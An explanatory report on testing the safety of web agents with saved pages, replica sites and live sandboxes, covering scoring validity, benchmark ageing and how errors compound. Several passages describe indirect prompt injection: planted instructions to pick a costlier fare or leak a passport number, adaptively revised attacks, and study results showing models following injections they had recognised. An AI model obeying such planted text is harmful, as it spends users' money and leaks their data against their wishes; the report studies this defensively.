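# What frozen-page tests can and cannot show about the safety of AI agents on the live web

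## Web agents, the three kinds of test, and what makes a test valid

A web agent is an AI system that carries out tasks for a user by reading web pages, clicking, typing and submitting forms. OpenAI's Dots, for example, are assistants inside ChatGPT that browse the web, send email and make purchases through whatever accounts the user connects. OpenAI opened them to its $20-a-month subscribers in December 2026 (Forlini, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026). It tracks their performance on errands such as booking classes, ordering groceries and unsubscribing from mailing lists. Meta and a startup called Instinct sell rival assistants.

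An agent with that kind of access can do damage as well as fail at its task, so developers and researchers test agents for safety. Many tests use snapshots, which are saved copies of web pages. Snapshots are cheap to use, look the same to every agent and don't allow real payments. How far a good result on snapshots carries over to the live web depends on which parts of the live pages the snapshots leave out.

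### The agent loop

Web agents work in a cycle. The harness, meaning the software around the model, turns the current page into something the model can read. The model picks an action, the harness carries it out in a browser, the website responds, and the cycle repeats with the resulting page. *Harness Matters* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveys 40 research papers and 68 open-source projects and divides an agent's work into four stages: interpreting the goal, perceiving the page, planning, and executing the action. Designs differ at every stage. Of the 68 projects, 67.7% encode the page as structured text and 39.8% use screenshots or rendered layouts (some do both), so two agents built on the same model can receive quite different input.

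Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a single ticket from York to Edinburgh for Friday, arriving before noon, for at most £60. The agent opens the rail company's site, enters the stations and the date, and gets a list of trains. The 08:02 costs £54 and arrives in time, so the agent clicks on it. At checkout the total is £61.50, because the site has added a £7.50 seat charge that the buyer can remove. A careful agent removes the charge and checks that the total is back to £54 before paying, while a careless one pays £61.50 for a non-refundable ticket.

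A little notation helps to show what different tests leave out. Let s_t be the web state at step t: everything that decides what an action will do, including page content, selected options, the login, account data and the company's server records. The agent sees only the part of s_t that the harness extracts, and chooses an action a_t. Then

s_{t+1} = F(s_t, a_t, e_t)

where F is the behaviour of the website and e_t is whatever happens elsewhere in the meantime, such as another customer taking the last £54 seat. In a closed-loop test the next page depends on a_t, as it does on the real site. In an open-loop test the evaluator has chosen the next page in advance, and a_t makes no difference to it.

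### One ticket, three tests

In a *snapshot test*, also called offline evaluation, the evaluator might record a person buying this ticket and save every page along the way. Mind2Web is the most widely used collection of such recordings. The evaluator then shows the agent the saved pages in order and compares each click it proposes with the click the person made. The fares, wording and layout are real, as of the day of the recording, but the agent's actions have no effect. If it chooses the 08:30 at £52, which would suit the user just as well, the next page still shows the 08:02. As Xue, Qi and colleagues noted in *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025), agents on cached pages can only follow the route the annotator took. This can also hide mistakes, because an agent that overlooks the seat charge still moves on to a payment page showing £54, where the person in the recording had already removed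 the charge.

A *simulated test* gives the agent a working website that belongs to the evaluator. WebArena, a set of self-hosted replica sites, is the standard example, though some evaluators have a model generate the pages instead. Here the evaluator builds a small rail-booking site with a timetable, a checkout and a pretend card. The agent can take the 08:30, go back, change its selection or pay too much, and the site responds each time. Afterwards the evaluator can check the site's database to see what the agent bought and for how much. The loop is closed, but F is now the evaluator's own. Fares change only if someone has programmed them to, and the seat charge exists only if someone thought to include it. According to *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026), mock websites also offer a limited range of designs and interactions, and often lack the advanced date pickers,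 pop-ups and embedded frames that are common on commercial sites.

In a *live-sandbox test*, the agent uses the rail company's actual website from an isolated browser, and the evaluator blocks harmful effects or confines them to test accounts. ClawBench, for example, blocks only the final request that would commit the order. The fares are current, the login is real, and the cheap seat may sell out while the agent is reading the page. But the purchase never goes through, so no money moves, no confirmation arrives, and the agent never has to deal with a ticket it should not have bought.

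The live test is the most realistic of the three and the hardest to repeat. *TimeWarp* (2026), a benchmark built around changes in website design, gives three reasons for staying off the live web. Meaningful changes to a website happen over long periods, so evaluators would have to keep repeating the experiment to test agents against them. Content updates that evaluators can't control make results hard to reproduce, and CAPTCHAs and other bot checks interfere with automated runs. Akkil and colleagues also point out that the same site can show a different layout, or a compulsory cookie banner, to a visitor from another country. If an agent scores higher than another tested a month earlier, the website may be the reason. As a compromise, *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026), which deals with security benchmarks more broadly, suggests keeping a stable set of tasks for comparison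 over time and adding a live set that evaluators keep refreshing.

### Page, path and attack

So far the website has contained no attacks. An *indirect prompt injection* is an instruction planted in content that an agent reads, meant to turn it away from the user's task. On the rail site, it could be a line in a customer review saying that booking assistants must always choose the flexible fare. The usual measure of the danger is the *attack success rate*, the share of attacked tasks in which the attacker's goal is reached. This rate means little without the number of attempts allowed. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 against injections that had appeared on real websites. The injections worked on 2.05% of tasks when used word for word, and on 30.66% when the attacker could revise them over as many as 64 attempts. For the same reason,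 OpenAI wants evaluators of safeguards to report the attack strategy, the harness and the effort they allowed, according to its guidance on third-party evaluations.

A test can therefore freeze three separate things. Freezing the *page* means saving its content at one moment, so e_t drops out and nothing that happens later on the real site reaches the agent. Freezing the *path* means showing the same next page whatever the agent did, so a_t drops out. Freezing the *attack* means keeping the planted text the same however the agent responds. Evaluators call such an attack static, and they call an attack adaptive if they revise it in response to the agent's behaviour.

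Researchers commonly sort tests into "offline" and "online", which groups the first two kinds, recordings and replicas, together as offline. The comparison table in Dong, Fu and colleagues' *WebRetriever* (2026) is more useful because it has a separate column for whether the agent can interact with the environment. It lists Mind2Web as real pages without interaction and WebArena as semi-real pages with interaction. Both are offline, but an agent that takes a wrong turn in WebArena has to continue from where that turn leads.

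Whether an attack is adaptive is also independent of whether the page is frozen. Chen and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on frozen pages. They reset a sandbox to the same checkpoint before each attempt, inserted a candidate injection, ran the agent, and used a record of the failure to write the next candidate. They could change the injection's wording, formatting and position, but not the user's task or the rest of the page.

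In the reverse case, which occurs on the open web, an agent visits a live page containing a static attack that someone wrote once and left there. In April 2026 Google described a search for known injection patterns in Common Crawl, an archive that adds two to three billion web pages a month. Such a search will miss unusual patterns. Its researchers found pranks, attempts to make AI assistants recommend a business, text meant to keep agents away, and a small number of attempts to steal data or delete files. Most seemed to be the work of individual site owners running experiments or playing jokes, and few were sophisticated, though the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

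| Set-up | Page | Path | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded purchase, scored click by click | Saved | Fixed | None |
| Detector judging one attacked page | Saved | No path | Static |
| Revised injections in a sandbox (Chen and colleagues) | Saved | Open, within the sandbox | Adaptive |
| Replica rail site with a planted review | Built by the evaluator | Open | Static, unless the evaluator revises it |
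| Public website with an old prank in its code | Live | Open | Static |

Making one part of a test more realistic therefore does not make the other parts more realistic. An evaluator who moves a fixed list of injections from saved pages to live websites learns how the agent handles live websites, but not how it would handle an attacker who tries again.

### Failing at a task and causing harm

An agent that gives up on the list of trains fails and wastes a few minutes of the user's time, while one that pays £61.50 fails and loses the user money. An agent can also do harm and still get a perfect score for task success, for example if it buys the right ticket for £54 but also follows a planted instruction to send the user's passport number to a stranger.

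Users seem to make the same distinction. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) describes a study in which 20 university students completed five everyday tasks with an agent called OpenClaw. They were often willing to accept imperfect output, but not unauthorised actions whose results were irreversible or visible to other people. The sample was small and unusual because the students already knew AI tools well, so the study is better evidence that the distinction matters to people than of how widely they share it.

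An agent's competence also affects how much harm a test measures, because an agent has to be fairly competent before it can do much damage. If an agent reaches the payment page in 30 of 100 runs of the ticket task and overpays in 6, its rate of harm is 6% per run but 20% per opportunity. A better model that reaches the payment page in 90 of 100 runs and overpays at the same 20% rate will overpay 18 times, so its rate of harm per run is three times as high even though it is just as careful.

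Wu and colleagues designed their security tests to account for this problem. For every attack task, they made a twin that requires the same interactions without the attack. They count a failed attack as a successful defence only if the agent can complete the twin; otherwise they attribute the result to lack of ability. They also included tasks with no injected instruction or deceptive content, and agents behaved unsafely in some of those too, through ordinary carelessness.

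### Construct validity and external validity

Two ideas from measurement theory help in judging what a test result is worth. The first is *construct validity*, which concerns whether a test measures the property it is said to measure. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl gave the term its modern meaning. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) describes a construct as an attribute that nobody can observe directly, such as whether an agent is safe to trust with a payment card. A test can record that the agent clicked the same button as the annotator, but someone has to argue for the link between that observation and safety.

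*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) lists several kinds of evidence that such an argument can use. One is content validity, which is whether the test covers the whole construct or just the part that is easy to measure. A safety test made up entirely of searches and fare comparisons would have poor content validity, since the user's main worry is the payment. Another is criterion validity, which is whether scores correlate with an outside measure of the same thing. For a web agent, that measure might be the rate of wrong purchases among real customers.

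Evaluators often don't clearly define what a test measures or show that the test measures it. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks. More than half of them had a contested definition of what they measured or no definition at all, and slightly under half had no reported justification or evidence of validity.

Chen and colleagues show that recognising an attack and resisting it are different constructs, though they are easy to confuse. They asked models whether each of a set of attacked pages contained an injection, and separately had the same models carry out a task on those pages. Across fifteen models, in 74.15% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it also correctly flagged that injection in the detection test. A high detection score is therefore evidence that a model can recognise attacks, but not that it resists them.

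Tests on live websites can also fail to measure what they are meant to. WebVoyager, a popular benchmark of tasks on 15 live sites, is supposed to measure how well agents navigate the web. Xue and colleagues wrote a crude agent that typed a query into Google, opened a result and looked for the answer there, without interacting with anything else on the site. It solved 51% of a sample of 100 tasks, so the benchmark was largely measuring web search.

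*External validity* concerns whether a result holds outside the test, which here means on the live web with real users. A test can lack it even if it has the first kind of validity. For example, a test may accurately measure how reliably an agent picks a train that meets the user's conditions from the saved list, but the agent may fail at the same task a week later because the company has redesigned the page. Averages can mislead for a similar reason. Akkil and colleagues tested Operator, an OpenAI agent from 2025, on 535 live tasks. It succeeded on 68.6% of them, but its success rate was 100% on Apple's website and 35% on Booking.com. Someone interested in train tickets should probably pay more attention to the Booking.com result than to the average.

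The conditions of a run can also distort results. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) gives the example of a step limit. If most failures are runs that hit the limit, a slightly more efficient agent will look much more accurate. The paper also lists CAPTCHAs and pop-ups. These can make an agent look safer than it is. For example, if a bot check stops an agent at the login page, the agent can't go on to buy the wrong ticket. The evaluator records no harm, and the developer releases the agent. A customer then logs in by hand, and the agent reaches the checkout for the first time. If it buys the wrong ticket there, the test has produced a *false clearance*, which is a pass in testing followed by a failure in the real setting. This can happen even when every page in the test is live.

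## How frozen-page tests are built, scored and outdated

Most frozen-page tests follow a design that researchers developed in 2023 and 2024 to test agents on pages from real websites without sending them to the live sites. Safety researchers later adapted the design by planting attacks in saved pages.

### Recording people at work

For *Mind2Web*, Deng, Gu and colleagues (2023) chose 137 websites popular in the US and hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Each worker proposed a realistic task for a site and carried it out in a browser that recorded every step. A step consists of an element on the page, such as a button or text box, and an operation (click, type or select). The browser also recorded the page's code, layout and network traffic. The researchers checked every recording, cut unnecessary steps and discarded 61 of the 2,411 tasks. The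 remaining 2,350 tasks average 7.3 steps. Because they removed the unnecessary steps, the dataset contains hardly any of the pages an agent would reach after making a mistake.

A step succeeds if the agent chooses an acceptable element and the right operation, and a task succeeds only if every step does. The evaluator scores each step separately and gives the agent the correct history of earlier actions, regardless of what it proposed on the previous page. In the original experiments, the model with the best step score on familiar websites got 52.0% of steps right but only 5.2% of whole tasks.

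For *WebLINX*, Lù, Kasner and Reddy (2024) recorded conversations instead of single requests. Eight trained annotators worked in pairs, one giving instructions by chat and the other controlling the browser. They produced 2,337 demonstrations on 155 websites, averaging 43 turns each. The instructor could change the goal partway through, so there was no fixed end state to check, and the researchers scored each turn by its similarity to the recording. For a click, they took the box around the element the model chose and the box around the element the person clicked, and divided the area the boxes shared by the total area they covered. For text typed into a field, they multiplied this overlap by a measure of how many short character sequences the two texts had in common. The wrong type of action scored zero.

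A similarity score can rank a harmful error above an answer that would probably work. Suppose the person in the rail recording typed "12 June 2026" into the date field. A model that types "13 June 2026" would buy a ticket for the wrong day, but it scores about 0.73 out of 1 because most of the character sequences match. A model that types "12/06/2026", which a British rail site would probably read as the right day, scores about 0.24. Lù and colleagues give booking the wrong flight as an example of the harm an agent could do.

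Recordings covered a wider variety of websites than replicas did. The comparison table in *WebLINX* lists six websites or domains for WebArena, a set of replica sites, against 137 for Mind2Web and 155 for WebLINX, which both use recordings. Recording pages avoided the huge job of building working copies of that many modern websites.

### Two wrong clicks with the same score

On the rail site's checkout page, the person in the recording unticks a box to remove the seat charge. One agent clicks "Edit booking" instead, which on the real site would open a page where it could remove the charge. Another agent clicks "Pay now". Neither click matches the recording, so both agents score zero for the step. Both then see the same saved page with a total of £54. On the real site, the first agent would have bought the right ticket in slightly more steps, and the second would have bought a non-refundable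 ticket above the user's £60 limit. If an agent gets 85% of steps right, the evaluator can't tell from the score whether the other 15% were harmless detours or unwanted payments.

Some mismatches are even more trivial. According to *ScribeAgent* (2024), Mind2Web's scoring marked an agent wrong for choosing an element nested inside the recorded one, even though both elements did the same thing. The agent also lost marks for clicking a text field before typing in it.

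*GUI-Libra* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem formally. At any point in a task, several actions may be valid, meaning that they would move the task forward, but the recording contains only one. A match is therefore good evidence that the agent's action was valid, but an action that doesn't match may also be valid. Let M be the average probability that the agent takes the recorded action, and η the average probability that it takes a valid action that isn't in the recording. The agent's true rate of valid actions is M + η, but the evaluator measures only M.

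This can rank a worse agent above a better one. Suppose that, given the list of trains, agent A picks the recorded train in 30 of 100 runs, another suitable train in 65, and an unsuitable one in 5. Agent B picks the recorded train in 60 of 100 runs and an unsuitable one in 40. B's snapshot score is twice as high as A's, although B picks an unsuitable train eight times as often.

Yang and colleagues also derive a lower bound on J, the probability that the agent completes a task of at most H steps:

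J ≥ 1 − H · C · (1 − M − η)

C measures how much more often the agent visits any given page than the people in the recordings did. The bound applies only if the agent never reaches a page that is missing from the recordings. For a seven-step task with C = 1, the best possible case, and an agent with M = 0.60 and η = 0.38, the bound guarantees a success rate of at least 86%. An evaluator who knows only M and assumes that η is zero gets 1 − 7 × 0.40 = −1.8, which guarantees nothing. So an excellent agent can have a mediocre snapshot score. Even a perfect match shows only that the action advanced the task, because the person in the recording may have been careless, for example by agreeing to share data that the site didn't need.

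In *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*, Zheng, Gou and colleagues (2024) measured the size of the effect. They scored agents on 90 Mind2Web tasks using the snapshots, then on live websites after updating dates and replacing tasks that no longer worked. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed in full.

| Agent | Snapshots, no errors allowed | Snapshots, one error allowed | Live websites |
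|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-XL, fine-tuned on Mind2Web | 4.4% | 24.4% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4 | 1.1% | 12.2% | 13.3% |
| GPT-4V | 3.3% | 12.2% | 37.8% |
| GPT-4V, with a person locating the elements it described | 13.3% | 27.8% | 51.1% |

FLAN-T5 beat both GPT-4 and the unaided GPT-4V on the snapshots but came last on live websites. Even when the scoring allowed one error, FLAN-T5 scored twice as high as an agent that succeeded four times as often on the live web. Zheng and colleagues attribute the gap to tasks having several workable plans. FLAN-T5 had probably also learned the annotators' habits from its training data, which helps more with matching their clicks than with completing tasks. The comparison is imperfect because human judges decided whether live tasks had succeeded. All of these models are also old now, but the scoring problem doesn't depend on a model's age.

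The same experiment shows why people use snapshots despite their limitations. On the live sites, someone had to check actions before they ran to stop the agents from placing orders or changing user profiles. The researchers also left out every task that required a login. On a saved page, an agent can click "Pay now" repeatedly without placing a real order.

Researchers have tried to fix the scoring while keeping the recordings. For the test in *OpenCUA* (2025), annotators listed several acceptable actions at each step. The resulting scores correlated well with success in interactive tests limited to 15 steps. That limit gives agents little chance to recover from mistakes, and a recording can't measure recovery. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026) proposes giving the agent its own earlier reasoning as history wherever its action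 matched the recorded one, and the recorded history wherever it didn't. This makes the test more like real use, but it still puts the agent back on the recorded path after every mistake.

Snapshots are also well suited to controlled experiments. *Guides That Cause Actions* (2026) introduces a set of 541 tasks on which the same model gets the same score every time, with 5,293 steps taken from successful runs on WebArena. The experiment tested whether a model's written description of its next step affects the action it then takes. Supplying the correct description raised accuracy from 42.2% to 68.4%, and supplying one from a different step lowered it to 5.5%. On live websites, the researchers would have had to separate these effects from changes in the sites and in the judge model. Snapshots are also easier to score because the right answer on a saved page is known in advance. Akkil and colleagues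 point out that constant changes to live sites make it hard to verify success automatically.

### Attacks on saved pages

Safety researchers can use saved pages to study an agent's own actions or attacks on the agent. WebGuard, a dataset of web actions that people have labelled by risk, supports the first use. The largest recent example of the second is *BrowseSafe++* (October 2026). Chen and colleagues collected injections, which are instructions meant to redirect an agent, from pages that a deployed browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. A classifier and a set of text patterns picked out 1,152,315 candidate pages. The researchers removed duplicates, masked personal information, and asked three models, twice each, whether each page contained an injection. They kept the 5.3% of pages that received at least four yes votes out of six. A model then replaced the real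 names and brands with invented ones but left the injection unchanged.

Each attacked page has a clean copy that is identical except that it lacks the injection. After further checks, 38,675 pairs remained, of which 32,187 contain injections from production websites and 6,488 reuse injections from an earlier dataset. Each page comes in four forms: HTML, simplified text in Markdown, an accessibility tree (the structured outline that browsers give to screen readers) and a screenshot.

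The twins are perhaps the best argument for using snapshots in safety work. Both pages in a pair share the same topic, layout and writing style, so only the injection can explain a difference in the result. Without twins, a detector might do well just by learning that attacked pages tend to be forum threads and clean ones tend to be shops. Evaluators who don't control a website would struggle to set up one such comparison on the live web, let alone 38,675.

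Detection rates on *BrowseSafe++* are probably higher than they would be on the full range of attacks on the web, because of how the researchers found the injections. A page entered the dataset only if the classifier or a known pattern picked it out and the models then mostly agreed that it contained an injection. Attacks subtle enough to escape all of these checks are missing.

In the detection test, sixteen models classified each of 18,350 pages by whether it contained an injection. The table gives some results for the HTML version. F1 combines the share of flagged pages that contain an attack with the share of pages containing an attack that the model flags, and a perfect score is 100. The false-alarm rate is the share of clean pages that the model flags.

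| Detector | F1 | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98.29 | 1.35% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.55 | 14.32% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.32 | 20.99% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.50 | 4.03% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.76 | 1.41% |

Llama 3.1 8B raises few false alarms because it hardly flags anything. BrowseSafe-Guard is a small detector that Chen and colleagues trained on 29,500 pairs from the same dataset, which may partly explain its lead. Its F1 is lower, at about 93, on the other two text formats. Checking 1,000 pages with it costs about $0.18, compared with $18.95 to $180.61 for the frontier models.

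Half of the test pages contain an attack, which makes the false alarms look less serious than they would be in practice. If only one page in 1,000 contained an attack, then at the rates above GPT-6 Astra would catch about 97 of the 100 attacks in 100,000 pages and raise about 14,300 false alarms. BrowseSafe-Guard would catch about 98 and raise about 1,350 false alarms, so more than nine in ten of the pages it flagged would be clean. There could be fewer false alarms in practice, because the clean twins come from the kinds of page where people plant injections and may be unusually hard to tell apart from attacks. Still, a detector's F1 on a dataset where half the pages contain attacks is not a reliable forecast of how it will behave in a browser.

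The results also depend on how the evaluator presents the page. GPT-5.4 nano has an F1 of 78.43 on its best text format and 37.53 on screenshots. GPT-OSS 20B catches 73.70% of attacks in its best text format, but 87.68% if a flag in any of the three text formats counts. An evaluator should therefore test a model on the format its harness will use.

Refusals also complicate the scoring. Claude Fable 5.1 refused to classify 41.99% of the attacked HTML pages and 18.23% of the clean ones. Its false-alarm rate is 6.53% if the evaluator excludes refusals and 23.57% if the evaluator counts them as flags. Which figure is more useful depends on what the browser does when the model refuses.

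### Flagging an injection and following it

Chen and colleagues also gave fifteen of the models tasks on the attacked pages and found that the models had flagged 74.15% of the injections they followed (8,182 of 11,035).

The models saw the same page in both tests. In the detection test, the model acted as a security classifier with no user task. In the task test, it acted as an assistant with access to the user's accounts and with simulated tools for opening links, sending email, submitting forms and saving notes. Its instructions were to do everything the request needed without stopping for confirmation. A judge model decided from the answer and the attempted tool calls whether the assistant had followed the injection.

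The 74.15% is the share of followed injections that the models also flagged, not the share of flagged injections that they followed. The second share is much lower for most of the strong models. GPT-6 Astra both flagged and followed the injection on 1.59% of pages, GPT-5.5 on 1.97%, and Claude Sonnet 5 on 19.74%. The models' published accuracy and false-alarm rates imply that the fifteen models flagged, on average, a little under 80% of all attacked pages in the Markdown format, which Chen and colleagues used for this comparison. So models recognised the injections they followed almost as often as they recognised injections overall. Pooling the models hides differences between them, but there is little sign here that being able to spot an attack protects a model from it.

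GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 show why this matters for construct validity. Their F1 scores on Markdown are nearly identical, at 88.96 and 89.54, yet Sonnet 5 flagged and followed injections ten times as often as GPT-5.5. A developer who chose between them using the detection test would miss this difference. The detection score is a reasonable measure for a product that sends every page to a separate classifier and blocks the ones it flags. If the agent just reads the page and continues with the task, the developer needs to measure what the agent does.

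In the task test, the instruction not to stop for confirmation removed a safeguard that a real product might have. The judge counted even partial compliance as following the injection, such as adopting a tone that only the injection had asked for. The rates of following might be very different with another prompt or a stricter judge. The injections were also static, and attackers who revise theirs do far better.

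### How snapshots age

A saved page becomes outdated as the live website changes. In 2025, less than two years after Mind2Web was released, Xue and colleagues checked a random sample of 650 of its tasks to build a live benchmark. They found that 47% were invalid or had outdated recorded paths. Some websites had changed their structure or dropped a feature that the task needed.

Scores remain repeatable as a test ages. An agent tested on Mind2Web today will see the same pages as an agent tested in 2023, so researchers can still compare the two. But the scores lose external validity, because they increasingly describe how well an agent would handle websites that no longer exist. Researchers can't detect this from the scores alone, so they have to check the live sites, as Xue and colleagues did.

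An outdated path doesn't necessarily mean an agent would fail on the new site. People usually cope with redesigns, and *TimeWarp* tests whether agents do too. It uses three websites (an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop), each in six designs modelled on different periods of the web. The 231 goals and the underlying data are the same in every design, so any change in the success rate comes from the design.

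When Qwen-3 VL 8B, a small open model that can read both text and images, worked from screenshots with numbered elements, it succeeded on 2.6% to 21.4% of tasks, depending on the design. When it read the page's HTML or accessibility tree instead, the gap between its best and worst designs was only 7 to 8 percentage points. People succeeded on about 97% of tasks whatever the design.

Training on only the oldest design made the text model Qwen-3 4B worse on modern pages. Without any training, it succeeded on 22.0% of tasks on the oldest design and 18.8% on the fifth, which represents the modern web. After training on the oldest design, it succeeded on 23.0% of tasks there, but its success rate fell steadily with each newer design, to 9.7% on the fifth. Training the same model in the same way on all of the first five designs worked much better, with a success rate of 29.7% on a sixth design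 that the model had not seen.

These are small models with low success rates, and frontier agents may well cope better with redesigns. *TimeWarp* also measures task completion, not harm caused along the way. But its results suggest that developers should be most suspicious of old snapshots when an agent relies on screenshots or was trained on recordings from the same period as the test. An agent trained on such recordings can score well on Mind2Web partly because both it and the test are out of date.

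The attacks in a frozen-page test also become outdated. Chen and colleagues recorded when each production injection appeared and sorted the injections by type, position on the page and goal. They had seen 481 combinations of the three by the end of 2025 and 614 by September 2026. A test that used only the 2025 injections would lack 133 of these, or more than a fifth. Injections that try to give the agent a new role also rose from 21.4% of the total in the last quarter of 2025 to 34.8% in the third quarter of 2026. New combinations seem to be getting rarer, though, falling from about ten per 1,000 distinct injections in each of the first two quarters of 2026 to five per 1,000 in the third.

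Because the injections have dates, evaluators can test a detector on attacks that appeared after its training data ends, which is a fairer test of how it will handle future attacks. Evaluators rarely check how saved pages hold up over time. Someone has to visit the shop's live site to learn whether a 2023 checkout page still resembles the current one.

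## How errors build up over a long task

Even if every saved page is up to date, a snapshot test shows the same sequence of pages whatever the agent clicks. Suppose the agent buying the ticket from York to Edinburgh clicks "Return" instead of "Single". On the live rail site, it would next see trains in both directions and a higher price. It might notice the mistake and go back, or it might buy a return. In the snapshot test, it loses the mark for that one step and continues from the list of single tickets.

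The resulting score measures how often the agent makes a mistake at a step when all the earlier steps were correct. The user's risk also depends on how many steps the task has and on what the agent does after a mistake.

### From one step to forty

The simplest calculation assumes that every step has the same probability ε of being unsafe, whatever happened earlier. Each step is then safe with probability 1 − ε, and all T steps are safe with probability (1 − ε)^T. So

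P(at least one unsafe step) = 1 − (1 − ε)^T

Suppose the user asks the agent to arrange a weekend in Edinburgh, including a train, a hotel, a restaurant and a message to a friend, and the task takes 40 steps. If 0.5% of steps are unsafe, the chance that the agent does something unsafe during the task is 1 − 0.995^40, or about 18%. For that risk to fall to 1%, only about one step in 4,000 could be unsafe.

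An evaluator can't get ε by subtracting a snapshot score from 100%, because a click that doesn't match the recording may be harmless. In the 2024 experiment by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4V got about 63% of steps right on saved pages, with a person locating the elements it described. If every step marked wrong had been fatal, it would have completed about 4% of seven-step tasks (0.63^7), but it completed 51.1% of tasks on live websites. Many of the steps marked wrong must have been other ways of doing the task, or mistakes that the agent could correct.

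### When one mistake leads to another

The formula above also assumes that a mistake doesn't make the next one more likely. Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell studied what happens without that assumption in imitation learning, where a program learns to copy an expert from recordings. Their result appears in a later paper by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*.

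Let ε now be the probability that the program chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the situations the expert encounters. This is close to what a snapshot test measures. Let J be the expected total cost of a task with T steps, where each step costs between 0 and 1. Then

J(program) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

The probability that the program leaves the expert's path at some point is at most Tε. In the worst case, it never returns and incurs the maximum loss of 1 on every remaining step. At most T steps remain, so the expected loss from leaving the path is at most Tε × T, or T²ε.

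The table shows how errors build up when ε = 0.5%. The "never recovers" column assumes a constant 0.5% chance at each step of making the first mistake, and every step after that mistake is bad.

| Steps | Chance of at least one mistake, if independent | Expected bad steps, instant recovery | Expected bad steps, never recovers | Upper bound, T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.9% | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.5 |
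| 40 | 18.2% | 0.20 | 3.8 | 8 |
| 80 | 33.0% | 0.40 | 14.3 | 32 |

Doubling a task from 40 to 80 steps doubles the expected number of bad steps if the agent recovers immediately from each error, and nearly quadruples it if the agent never recovers.

Ross and colleagues also cite an example by Matti Kääriäinen that closely resembles a snapshot test. A program predicts each item in a sequence from the one before it. With a 0.5% error rate, it makes an average of 0.2 mistakes in 40 items if it is always given the correct previous item, but 3.6 mistakes, according to Kääriäinen's formula, if it has to use its own previous answer.

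The bound assumes that the task has a fixed maximum length, that the penalty for any step is at most 1, and that ε is the true average over the expert's situations, not an estimate from a small sample. It also assumes that the program faces the same environment as the expert, so it doesn't cover a website that has changed since the recording. Because it assumes nothing about how the program behaves off the expert's path, the bound has to allow for the worst case, and most agents will do better.

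How much better depends on recovery. Ross and colleagues prove a second bound:

J(program) ≤ J(expert) + uTε

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If clicking "Return" adds two steps, and no other mistake adds more, then u = 2 and the bound for a 40-step task falls from 8 to 0.4. If the wrong action is buying a non-refundable ticket, the expert can't undo it, so u has to include the lost money.

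But in this second bound, ε is the error rate in the situations the program itself reaches, including those that follow its own mistakes. An evaluator can't measure that rate from a recording of someone else's path. Arguing that an agent is safe because it can recover from mistakes therefore requires watching the agent try to recover.

Ross and colleagues address this problem in training with a method called DAgger. The program acts, an expert says what they would have done in each situation it reached, and the program trains on those answers too. Evaluators could extend a snapshot test similarly by running agents on a working site, saving the pages the agents reach by mistake, and asking people to label the right action on each. These pages would be most useful for testing the agents that reached them, since other agents may make different mistakes.

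### Mistakes that cluster

Mistakes may also cluster because some tasks are harder than others. If 0.5% of all steps are unsafe, the share of 40-step tasks containing an unsafe step can range from 0.5%, if every step in the affected tasks is unsafe, to 20%, if each affected task has only one unsafe step. The 18% for independent mistakes is near the top of this range.

The original Mind2Web results show some sign that errors cluster within tasks. The best model got 52.0% of steps right on familiar websites. If its mistakes had been independent, it would have completed less than 1% of tasks of average length, but it completed 5.2%. Some of the difference arises because task lengths vary and short tasks are easier to complete. The rest is probably because the model did well throughout some tasks and badly throughout others.

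When errors cluster on particular websites, most users encounter fewer of them but a few encounter more. An agent that always misreads one company's checkout may still have an acceptable average across many websites, but a customer who uses that company every week will have the same problem every week.

The 20% ceiling holds only if the 0.5% rate applies to every page the agent visits. Suppose that 5 of the 40 steps are on unfamiliar pages after a wrong turn, and that 5% of steps there are unsafe. The risk for the whole task is 1 − 0.995^35 × 0.95^5, or about 35%. A snapshot test would still give 0.5% per step, since it contains none of those unfamiliar pages.

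### Snapshot scores and closed-loop results

Several studies have scored the same agents on recordings and in closed-loop tests. In one, Zheng and colleagues found that the agents' ranking on saved pages didn't hold on live websites. On the live sites, all the agents succeeded less often as tasks got longer. GPT-4V's disadvantage when it had to locate elements by itself also grew with task length, and Zheng and colleagues attribute this to location errors carrying over into later steps.

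In a more recent comparison, Yang and colleagues tested agents on a corrected version of the Mind2Web recordings and on Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on live websites. Some of their agents used a separate model, UGround, to locate elements on the screen. GUI-Libra is the family of small agents they trained themselves. The live scores are averages over two judge models.

| Agent | Steps right on recordings | Tasks completed on live websites |
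|---|---|---|
| GUI-Libra-8B | 50.5% | 28.0% |
| GPT-5 with UGround | 47.0% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 44.9% | 13.5% |
| GPT-4.1 with UGround | 40.1% | 29.7% |
| GPT-4o with UGround | 36.2% | 24.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 23.4% | 4.8% |

Qwen2.5-VL-32B beat GPT-4o by almost nine percentage points on the recordings but completed little more than half as many live tasks. Across the thirteen agents with both scores, the rank correlation was about 0.57. The same agent came last on both tests, but scores on the recordings were a poor predictor of which agent would do best live. Some of the disagreement may come from the tests using different tasks rather than from the difference between open and closed loops.

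GPT-5 also did worse on longer tasks in Online-Mind2Web. Xue and colleagues, who created the benchmark, classed tasks as easy if a person needed at most five steps and as hard if a person needed at least eleven. GPT-5's success rate fell from 40.0% on easy tasks to 14.3% on hard ones with one judge model, and from 45.0% to 24.7% with the other.

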